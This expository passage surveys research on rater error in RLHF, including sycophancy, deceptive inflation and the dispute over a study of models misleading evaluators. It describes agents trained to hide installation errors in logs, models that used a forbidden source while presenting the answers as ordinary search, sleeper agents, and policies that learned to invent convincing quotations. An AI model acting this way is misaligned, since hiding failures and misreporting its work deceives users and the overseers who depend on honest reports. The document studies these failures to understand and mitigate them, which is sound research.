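Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's scores back to the raters by looking at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores, and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under these assumptions, the average reward gap between the agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If raters choose it 60 per cent of the time in every mixed pair, the reward model scores it 0.41 higher.

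Agreement can win most comparisons without the reward favouring it on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses win 60 per cent of their comparisons, and the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1 per cent. Agreement still wins 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward favours correction on average. A few responses that almost always lose lower the average log-odds much more than they lower the win rate.

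Real preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and Shapira and colleagues allow for some misfit. If raters have a uniform 60 per cent preference for agreement and all the probabilities involved lie between 10 and 90 per cent, the learned reward is certain to favour agreement as long as the reward model's predicted win rates are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average. With a larger misfit, the reward may favour or penalise agreement.

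The raters are biased towards whatever the user appears to think, so their bias can affect prompts from both sides of a dispute without favouring either. A developer who balances the dataset politically may therefore still train a reward model that rewards agreement with the user.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two sources for the bias. Raters may prefer the answer that feels more supportive, even when they don't share the belief, or they may hold the same misconception and choose the answer that matches it. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, which is what we should expect if the second source matters much. They did not test this, but if true, it would be a reason to worry about ratings from live users, who nearly always judge answers to their own questions.

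They did measure how public reward models score agreement. They used factual questions where the user either adds a wrong guess or objects after a first answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. They then scored the responses with three open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

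Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The reward favoured the correction on most prompts, so training should make the policy more accurate on those. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

These figures do not isolate rater error, since nobody asked people to judge these particular responses. A small reward model may lack the information to assess whether muscle turns into fat. The two sets of instructions also produce different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. They did not control for length or how positive the wording was.

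A further test of whether the gap predicts behaviour split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N sampling on a different model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning responses, the direction of these changes was close to mathematically guaranteed. The result does show that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another model. A version of the same Llama model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

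### Whether more labels reveal the mistake

Ratings carry information about H. If two accounts of the world imply the same H, no number of ratings can tell them apart.

Suppose the developer of the three-answer policy cannot check any facts. The answers that raters score at 1.2 may be wrong and worth 0, or they may be better than the ordinary correct answers and really worth 1.2. If the policy writes these answers a share s of the time and ordinary correct ones otherwise, it loses s in the first case and 0.2 × (1 − s) in the second. The worst-case loss is smallest at s = 1/6, where the policy loses about 0.17 in either case. More ratings would not reduce this loss, because raters give the same score in both cases, but looking up a few answers would.

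In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to turn this kind of reasoning into an impossibility theorem for RLHF. On a fraction α of prompts, one action is worth γ more than a baseline and another γ less, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Raters favour the worse action on these prompts, choosing it with probability 1/2 + ε. On all other prompts, the actions are equally good. In one version of the paper, the theorem states that a learner with Q ratings must lose at least γ/5 in one of the two possible worlds if 8αQε² is below a constant.

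The assumptions give the theorem a narrower meaning than its name, "Murphy's Gap", suggests. The two worlds do not produce identical ratings, since raters lean one way in one world and the opposite way in the other. The proof bounds the probability of guessing the wrong world from below by

½ × e^(−8αQε²),

which shrinks as ratings accumulate. With α = 1 per cent and ε = 0.1, it is 18 per cent after 1,250 ratings and 0.02 per cent after 10,000. So the theorem concerns learners with too few ratings. A learner that knew the raters were backwards on these prompts could gather enough labels and do the opposite. One that trusted them would go wrong however many it gathered, but that follows from how it reads the labels, and the bound is silent about it.

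The stated loss is also too large when the affected prompts are rare. Always choosing the worse action loses 2γ on a fraction α of prompts, or 2αγ in total, which is less than γ/5 when α is below one tenth. The argument supports a loss of order αγ. Gaikwad also writes in the abstract of the latest version that any learner needs exponentially many samples, but this does not follow from an error bound that falls exponentially with the number of samples.

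Gaikwad's proposed solution is a calibration oracle, a source that flags the prompts on which raters are unreliable. According to the abstract, a learner with such an oracle needs on the order of 1/(αε²) queries. The lower bound for a learner without one stops applying at roughly the same number, so the two results together do not prove that the oracle helps. A flag is also not enough by itself, because ratings of the flagged prompts still favour the worse action. The learner must also know which way the ratings err or have a better judge to consult. The idea is more persuasive as practical advice, because a developer who knows where raters fail can concentrate a limited number of expert checks there.

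*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer result. In each of K rounds, a learner produces an output, compares it with the output of a fixed reference policy, and receives one label from each of M sources, which may be people or AI judges. Each source's probability of preferring the new output can differ from an ideal judge's, but for every source these differences add up to at most ω over all K rounds. Regret is the chance that an ideal judge prefers the best policy's output to the reference output, minus the same chance for the learner's output, summed over the K rounds.

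Shi and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω. They also give an algorithm that achieves about √(K/M) + ω when the effect of each action on the situation is known. This condition holds for a language model because each action just adds a token to the text. More sources reduce the first term, which comes from noise, but not the second.

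Suppose every source is off by 5 percentage points in each of 10,000 rounds, so that ω = 500. The noise term is 50 with four sources and 10 with a hundred, but ω is 500 in both cases. Since ω grows in proportion to the number of rounds, K, the guaranteed loss per round never shrinks. If the raters' errors shrank with experience, so that ω grew more slowly than K, the average loss could still go to zero.

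The proof of the ω term uses two worlds whose labels have the same distribution. Each world has two actions, one that beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and one that ties with it, and the worlds differ only in which action is the good one. The sources flip fair coins in both worlds, so a learner can only guess, and in at least one world it picks the wrong action at least half the time. With the numbers above, that is a loss of at least 250 over the 10,000 rounds.

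Treating systematic rater errors as random noise can greatly increase regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an algorithm that pools all the labels and treats all error as random has regret of order ω√K. At ω = 5 and K = 10,000 this is 500, against about 55 for their own algorithm with four sources. The pooling algorithm treats a biased estimate as reliable and keeps choosing the actions that the bias favours. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons that are still uncertain. However, it needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and its guarantee no longer holds if that limit is too low.

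The worst case may be far from what ordinary raters do. The theory also takes ω as given, and ω has to hold for any sequence of policies, including one that drifts towards whatever the sources overrate. In the three-answer example, raters misjudge 10 per cent of the outputs at the start and 55 per cent at t = 10, so a developer who estimated ω from the early rounds would set it much too low.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency among annotators in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. H can therefore depend heavily on whose ratings the developer keeps, although the reversals alone don't show which set of ratings is closer to the truth. *Rater State Bias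 in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a single rater's labels also shift with their state while working. If many raters shift in the same direction, a developer could mistake their agreement for reliability.

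## When raters cannot see what the model did

Some rater error comes from missing information rather than from haste or bias. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method Christiano and colleagues introduced that year, describes an early case. Human evaluators compared video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight.

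From that camera angle, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. A rater who replayed the clip ten times would probably have made the same choice, because the clip didn't show depth clearly. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

People who rate language models are often in a similar position. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down without having seen the web pages the model read. As models run more commands and use more tools, more of their work happens out of sight, and a false booking confirmation can look the same to a rater as a real one.

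### What the rater believes

Lang and colleagues separate what happened from what the rater is shown. Call the full course of events s and the visible part o(s), such as a video clip or a log file. The rater forms a belief B(s′ | o), which assigns a probability to each course of events s′ that might lie behind the observation o. Let G(s) be the true return, meaning how good the events really were. The rater values an observation at the average return under that belief:

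G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′).

Choices between two observations then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with G_obs as the score. For a policy π, J(π) is the average true return and J_obs(π) is the average return as the rater sees it. In the terms used so far, G is true quality, G_obs is the rater score, and the difference between them is rater error.

Lang and colleagues show that if the same events always produce the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, the return raters infer from what they observe, up to an added constant. Training therefore maximises J_obs, the expected value of G_obs, and fresh labels based on the same beliefs about what happened would not change that. The same holds for DPO.

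Lang and colleagues assume that the rater knows what they want and correctly averages over the possibilities. They admit that real people do neither reliably, and they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can misjudge events in either direction, and Lang and colleagues measure the two directions separately:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

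underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true return.

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower J.

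Neither definition requires any intent. "Deceptive" here means that a policy earns its ratings partly by causing false beliefs.

Overjustification can take time away from more useful work, even though the rater ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning. If the student instead spends the whole hour explaining, the advisor learns more about the work, but they have no time left to plan.

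The central theorem is that a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that does not maximise J_obs. The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals J_obs − J. The J_obs-optimal policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal one, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both. Higher overestimation error together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation error together with the lower J is overjustification.

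*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the average rater error must rise by at least as much as the true return falls. This also follows from the three-term identity for lost quality, because a policy that maximises the rater score leaves no positive rater-score gap.

The algebra would work for any source of rater error, including carelessness, but hidden information explains why the error can persist even among careful raters. The theorem doesn't determine how large the loss will be or imply that overrated policies are always bad. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which the J_obs-optimal policy looks better than it is but is still the best available, and another in which it looks worse than it is but is still the wrong choice.

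### A hidden installation error

A simplified version of their main example shows how the incentive works. An agent installs a piece of software, and the rater sees only the log. A successful installation is worth 1 and leaves a clean log. A failure with a visible error message is worth 0. The agent can also set its command to discard error messages, so that a failure leaves a clean log too. A hidden failure is worth −0.5, because the user then relies on software that wasn't installed.

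Suppose the rater believes that 80 per cent of clean logs are successes. A clean log is then worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7

to the rater, whereas a visible failure is worth 0. Whenever an installation fails, the agent earns a higher rating by hiding the error. If half of all installations succeed, the two possible policies compare as follows.

| | Shows errors | Hides errors |
|---|---|---|
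| True return (J) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Return as the rater sees it (J_obs) | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Average overestimation error | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average underestimation error | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Hiding errors doubles the rating, even though it halves the true return. The rater overrates each hidden failure by 1.2, and hidden failures are half of the second policy's output. Both policies have the same underestimation error because the rater slightly distrusts every clean log, even those from real successes. Hiding errors is therefore deceptive inflation without overjustification.

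Now suppose the rater learns that only 20 per cent of clean logs are successes. The value of a clean log falls to 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which is less than the rating for a visible failure, so hiding a failure no longer improves the model's rating. If a share q of clean logs are successes, a clean log is worth 1.5q − 0.5, and hiding a failure improves the rating only when q is above 1/3.

### Trusting and suspicious raters

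Making raters more suspicious can backfire, as the full version of the example shows. The agent first installs a graphics driver, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Installing CUDA is worth 10 if it succeeds, −5 if it visibly fails, and −5 − r if it fails and the agent hides the failure. Successes always appear in the log, so if CUDA is absent from the log, either the agent never tried to install it or it hid a failure.

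Let p_H be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. Hiding pays whenever

p_H < 5 / (5 + r).

At r = 1 the threshold is 83 per cent, so a rater who is 80 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure still rates silence above a visible failure, because the visible failure is certain.

A rater above the threshold no longer rewards hiding failures, but may penalise an agent that had good reason not to try. Suppose CUDA would install successfully only 10 per cent of the time. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, for a true return of 1. If the rater is 90 per cent sure that silence hides a failure, this policy gets a rating of −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors visible has a true return of −2.5, but the rater judges it accurately and so prefers it to stopping. RLHF therefore trains the agent to make an attempt that will probably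 fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is known as overjustification.

In a second task the agent installs Python and then, optionally, the NumPy library. By default a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so silence means either that it succeeded or that the agent never tried. The agent can also choose a verbose log, which proves success, but the rater would rather not read it. A very trusting rater gives the agent credit for an installation it never attempted, while with a sceptical rater the proof in the verbose log outweighs the rater's dislike of reading it.

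Lang and colleagues tested these predictions with a simulated rater. For each task, they trained a small reward model on all 28 pairs of event sequences, using the exact probabilities of the rater's choices, and computed the best policy under the learned reward. They also ran a version of RLHF that was given the rater's belief and accounted for it. The penalty r was 1 in every case.

| Task and chance of success | What the rater makes of silence | Standard RLHF | RLHF that knows the belief | Best policy |
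|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Shows errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries, shows errors | Stops after driver | Stops after driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Never tries | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Uses verbose log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases, while the version given the rater's belief found it in three. Each result was the same in ten training runs. When Lang and colleagues varied the rater's belief and the penalty, the behaviour switched where the theory predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy task. These experiments check the mathematics, but they involve no language model or human rater, so they cannot show how often the problem arises in practice.

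Li and colleagues trained three small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching for information. The models also had access to a forbidden source that contained the correct answers, and the reward depended only on success at the task. Before training, the models used the forbidden source on fewer than 1 per cent of questions. After training, they used it on almost all of them, and the share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33 per cent to zero. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the answer presented the forbidden material as the result of an ordinary search.

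The near-total switch shows that training can lead a model to rely almost entirely on a shortcut that the evaluation does not cover. It does not predict how commercial systems will behave, because no person rated these answers and the experimenters planted the shortcut themselves.

### A rater who knows the policy

Lang and colleagues also consider a rater who knows which policy produced the observations, understands how the environment works and reasons perfectly about probabilities. For such a rater, J_obs equals J under every policy. With the agent that hides every error and succeeds half the time, this rater knows that half of the clean logs are successes and values each log at 0.25, the policy's true return. Each estimate is still off by 0.75, too low for successes and too high for failures, but the errors cancel on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic and point out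 that such a rater could give correct feedback without looking at any logs.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) extend this idea to a policy that changes between rounds. They study a formal game in which a person and an AI assistant want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant interferes with the person's observations if it takes an action that shows them less than another action with the same effects would. A person who knows the rules of the game, the assistant's starting policy and the rule for updating it can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things they consider 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Interference leaves them less certain but not systematically wrong, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" in this setting.

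Informed raters would put an end to hidden errors if they compared whole policies, since they would correctly value showing errors at 0.50 and hiding them at 0.25. But in RLHF, raters normally judge single outputs. The informed rater gives a clean log 0.25 and a visible failure 0, so hiding each failure still earns a higher rating. The result that J_obs equals J assumes that the rater's belief changes with the policy being considered. In training, the ratings reflect a belief about the policy that produced the outputs, and the policy then changes in response to those ratings.

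With these payoffs, hiding a failure lowers the agent's rating only if fewer than a third of clean logs are successes. That can never happen if more than a third of installations succeed, even if the agent hides every failure. Now suppose only 20 per cent succeed. If the agent hides every failure, an informed rater values a clean log at −0.2, and training pushes the agent towards showing failures. If it shows every failure, a clean log is worth 1, and training pushes it back towards hiding them. When the agent hides half of its failures, a clean log and a visible failure both earn 0, so training does not push the agent either way. The true return at this point is also 0, compared with 0.2 for an agent that always shows its failures. This assumes a rater who keeps up with every change in the policy, which real raters may not do.

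### What remains ambiguous when the belief is known

The developer could instead correct for the rater's belief. Lang and Forré (2025) illustrate this with the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If the developer knows the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, the developer can credit the praise to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the camera.

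This works only if the ratings contain enough information. Suppose the developer knows that the rater takes 80 per cent of clean logs for successes, and observes that the rater values a clean log at 0.7. Writing x for the value of a success and y for that of a hidden failure,

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.7.

The true values, x = 1 and y = −0.5, solve this equation, but so do x = 0.5 and y = 1.5. Under the second solution, a hidden failure is the best possible outcome, so an agent trained on it would be rewarded for hiding errors. More ratings of clean logs from the same rater would only confirm the 0.7. A second rater with the same values but a different belief would help. If the developer knows that this rater believes 20 per cent of clean logs are successes, and the rater values a clean log at −0.2, then 0.2x + 0.8y = −0.2. Only the true values satisfy both equations.

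Lang and colleagues prove in general that, apart from an added constant, two return functions lead to the same ratings exactly when their difference averages to zero under the rater's belief, for every observation the rater could receive. They call the set of such differences the ambiguity. In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. The ratings therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, and the learned return function may wrongly give a much higher value to success with errors suppressed than to success without. This is why, in the first row of the table, RLHF that accounted for the rater's belief still produced an agent that hid errors. The theory predicts ambiguity in the second row as well, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck.

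In the NumPy task the ambiguity disappears because the ratings of the visible outcomes determine the value of stopping early, and the rating of a silent log then gives the value of a quiet success. Small mistakes about the rater's belief then cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. If ambiguity remains, correcting for the belief can be worse than ignoring it, because some return functions that fit the ratings perfectly lead to even worse policies than standard RLHF does.

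Lang and colleagues also give an example in which standard RLHF doesn't find the best policy however the rater scores the outcomes. An excellent outcome and a poor one look identical to the rater, and a mediocre one looks different. The best action usually leads to the excellent outcome but occasionally to the mediocre one. If the rater scores the shared appearance above the mediocre outcome, the policy learns to aim for the poor outcome, because doing so produces that appearance every time. If the rater scores the shared appearance lower, the policy learns to aim for the mediocre outcome.

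A rater's belief is also difficult to write down in practice. Lang and Forré think it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to entire courses of events, and suggest that they judge by a few features they believe are present. In one of their examples, a rater evaluates code by its validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. The rater sees four programs in full but misses a vulnerability in one of them, much as the raters of the leap-year program saw all the code but missed the important part. Since the rater never believes that a vulnerability is present, the ratings don't show how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities, and are even compatible with a reward for adding more.

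Adding a fifth program with a vulnerability that the rater does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the rater still misses the other one. The developer can then work out how bad the rater considers vulnerabilities to be and apply that value to programs whose vulnerabilities the rater missed. But this requires knowing what the rater noticed and having another way to find what the rater missed. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models for both, but have not yet tested the idea.

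## Human evaluators misled after RLHF, and the dispute over that experiment

The misled raters in the last two sections were mostly invented or simulated. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF also leads models to mislead real people. They asked human evaluators to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, and compared the judgements with the known correct answers. They concluded that training made the model's wrong answers more convincing but did not make the model more accurate. The paper, presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, reports the best-known experiment on rater exploitation. A reanalysis presented at ICLR in 2026 found serious faults in how the models had been trained.

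The experiment used an automatic reward, not fresh human labels, to score every output during training. The evaluators saw only answers from the policy before and after training. The experiment therefore covers a single round, and any effect on the evaluators must have come from training on a reward that only approximated their judgement.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question is about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and has four possible answers. A panel of three to five people with no time limit had decided which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. True quality was 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of the argument.

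The second task was programming, using problems from the APPS dataset. The problems have about 34 tests each on average, and a program's true quality was 1 only if it passed every test for its problem.

Wen and colleagues started with two policies of 7 billion parameters each. They used Llama 2 for reading, fine-tuned on 531 examples of answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, fine-tuned on correct solutions to 2,148 problems. They then trained these policies by reinforcement learning against three rewards, two for reading and one for programming.

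The task-specific reading reward came from a model fitted to 8,525 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, taken from an earlier study in which the judges had no time limit. The general reading reward came from a model fitted to 38,716 choices from ChatbotArena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' replies.

For the programming task, the reward came from tests instead of a learned reward model. A program received 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average. A test counted as simple if many of the starting policy's programs passed it.

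This programming reward comes closest to a fallible rater with no extrapolation error, because it was computed exactly for every output during training. In effect, the policy was trained on the judgments of a rater who always runs two easy tests, much like the leap-year raters. The reward correlated with the human evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, while the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. True correctness correlated less strongly with the evaluators' verdicts, at 0.49.

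### What the evaluators got wrong

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelance website Upwork and kept 35 after a trial phase. They dropped people who were very inaccurate, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mostly computer science or electronic engineering students, and kept 10.

Evaluators on the reading task had three minutes per question and could see the full passage. Those on the programming task had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator knew which policy had produced an answer or saw the same question twice. Evaluators rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale, and anything above 50 per cent counted as approval. Correct judgements paid more than incorrect ones, for example $3 rather than $1.50 on a reading question.

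The evaluators judged both policies on 250 questions in each setting. Correctness barely changed, while the other measures moved as follows.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

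The error rate counts approvals of wrong answers and rejections of right ones. If correctness had stayed the same, the first two rows would be enough to separate these mistakes, because a wrongful approval raises the approval rate and a wrongful rejection lowers it. In programming, wrongful approvals would account for nearly all of the extra errors. With the task-specific reading reward, they would account for about 10.8 of the 15.6 extra points, and rejections of correct answers would account for the other 4.8. Training apparently made those reading answers harder to judge, whether they were right or wrong.

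The error rate of 58.5 per cent after training was worse than chance, and the 42.9 per cent before training was only slightly better than chance. Three minutes is very little time for this task, since reading a 5,000-token passage at an ordinary speed takes about fifteen minutes.

The false positive rate covers only the questions that both policies got wrong, roughly 100 per setting. When a reading question has two options, two wrong policies must have chosen the same one, so both were arguing for the same wrong answer. The rise from 41 to 65 per cent is therefore good evidence that the arguments themselves had become more convincing. The programming comparison is harder to interpret because two wrong programs can fail in very different ways.

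The error rate rose for 71 per cent of evaluators with the task-specific reading reward (p = 0.003), 76 per cent with the general one (p = 0.003) and 90 per cent in programming (p = 0.049), so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the results. The programming result, from only ten evaluators, is the weakest statistically. Evaluators also did not try less hard when judging the trained policy. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes for both policies, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

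### How wrong answers became convincing

The evaluators also explained their verdicts, and Wen and colleagues used these explanations to work out what had changed. On the reading task, both policies invented evidence, but the starting policy's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained policy's looked like real support. In one case, the trained policy defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

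The trained policy also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer, which could fool even an evaluator who looked them up. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. The reasoning errors that remained after training were subtler, such as a plausible but false causal claim.

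In programming, the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though training had not used those tests. In one pair of programs, the trained policy's passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests. The starting policy's passed 58.3 per cent of the APPS tests but was easier to recognise as wrong.

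The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators found them hard to read and relied more on testing. These programs contained fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The programming reward depended only on the results of running the code, so it directly rewarded passing easy tests but not being hard to read. Unreadable programs may well have misled the evaluators, but training cannot have favoured them for that reason. Their unreadability must be a by-product of something else, and the reanalysis suggests a possible cause.

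### Training on true correctness, and a failed probe

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness. A reading answer received a reward of 1 if it was the right option, and a program received 1 if it passed every test. Evaluators then judged the policies' outputs on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. On the reading task, the arguments were often unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and many evaluators answered that they were unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. This control suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, produced most of the misleading answers.

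Wen and colleagues also asked whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could catch the wrong answers that people missed. Earlier researchers had built one by comparing a model's activity when it answers "yes" and "no" when asked if it is a helpful AI. The probe worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Given one flawed and one sound program, it ranked them correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

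On the policy trained with RLHF, the same approach did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues replaced the simple comparison with a small trained network and tried many settings. They call the deliberately trained behaviour intended sophistry and their own result unintended sophistry, and they conclude that success in detecting the first does not carry over to the second. The probe may also have failed for a simpler reason. A sleeper agent has learned to tell when it should write bad code, but a small model that fails a hard problem may have no internal sign that its program is wrong for a probe to detect.

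### Stories cut short

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) began their reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, as an attempt to build on the experiment. They reran the published code for the reading task with the general reward and reproduced the pattern in training, where the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. The starting policy supplied with the code already answered "B" to 88.5 per cent of questions.

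Looking for the cause, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens before showing it to the policy. That is less than an eighth of what Llama 2 can take in and about a tenth of the average passage. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the cut stories with the originals, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the cut versions no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

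The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, but not the story. They therefore couldn't distinguish a false quotation from a real one, an extreme case of the hidden information described in the previous section. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't identify it, but the policy could still learn to sound more convincing.

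These limits matter because Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard pipeline and contrasted it with earlier studies that deliberately induced misleading behaviour. Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper never mentions the limits. This is not entirely fair, since an appendix table lists the inputs to each training stage and the passage is not among them. But a reader could easily miss this, and the table does not show that the policy saw a shortened story.

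### What the repair changed

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version of the reading task that used the general reward. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Llama 2 cannot take in texts that long, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B. The original experiment had asked the policy to answer first, but they told it to reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to distinguish verified quotations from unverified ones.

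Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward increased. In the original experiment, by their reading, it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

The repair changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but went back to the cut stories and the reward model that had no access to them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement to 72 per cent. But accuracy no longer fell during training. Either the new model or the new prompts had stopped the decline, and they did not test which. They write in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in their simulations, but this run contradicts that, because the reward hacking had gone while the information was still missing.

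Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original finding, since it counts only cases where the reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose while correctness stayed roughly constant, and a policy whose accuracy stays near chance could still produce that result with human evaluators.

The reanalysis included no new human study, so it is unknown whether even the fully repaired policy would give more persuasive wrong answers than before. Suppose the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve, rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as in the original experiment, while the policy's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. Evaluators would then approve a wrong answer on about 20 per cent of all questions, down from 24 per cent, even though each mistake would be harder to spot. A developer would probably welcome that exchange,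 but users who had learned to trust the model might not notice the remaining mistakes.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other reading setting, which used the task-specific reward, partly because each run with long texts took about three days on eight high-end processors. They point out that that setting's reward model was also not given the story, either during training or when scoring the policy's answers, and they see no reason why it would avoid the same problems.

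They barely tested programming. They confirmed that the starting policy solved about 35 per cent of problems, similar to the original figure, and found that the code limited both problem descriptions and solutions to 384 tokens. This truncated roughly 30 to 35 per cent of the descriptions, and some reference solutions would also have exceeded the limit. Such a limit encourages a policy to write dense code, which might explain why the trained programs were so hard to read. Still, they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect in programming.

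### The reply

The first version of the reanalysis, published in December 2025, included a response from Wen and colleagues. They stand by the claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, noting that they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They think that using a reward a model can exploit does not make the exploitation intentional, since most practical rewards have flaws. They also argue that their rewards differed enough from real evaluators that the model was not directly trained to mislead people.

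The researchers describe the study as a model organism, meaning a model built to show a problem under controlled conditions, and say the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article. They also note that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts. The largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many smaller ones cannot.

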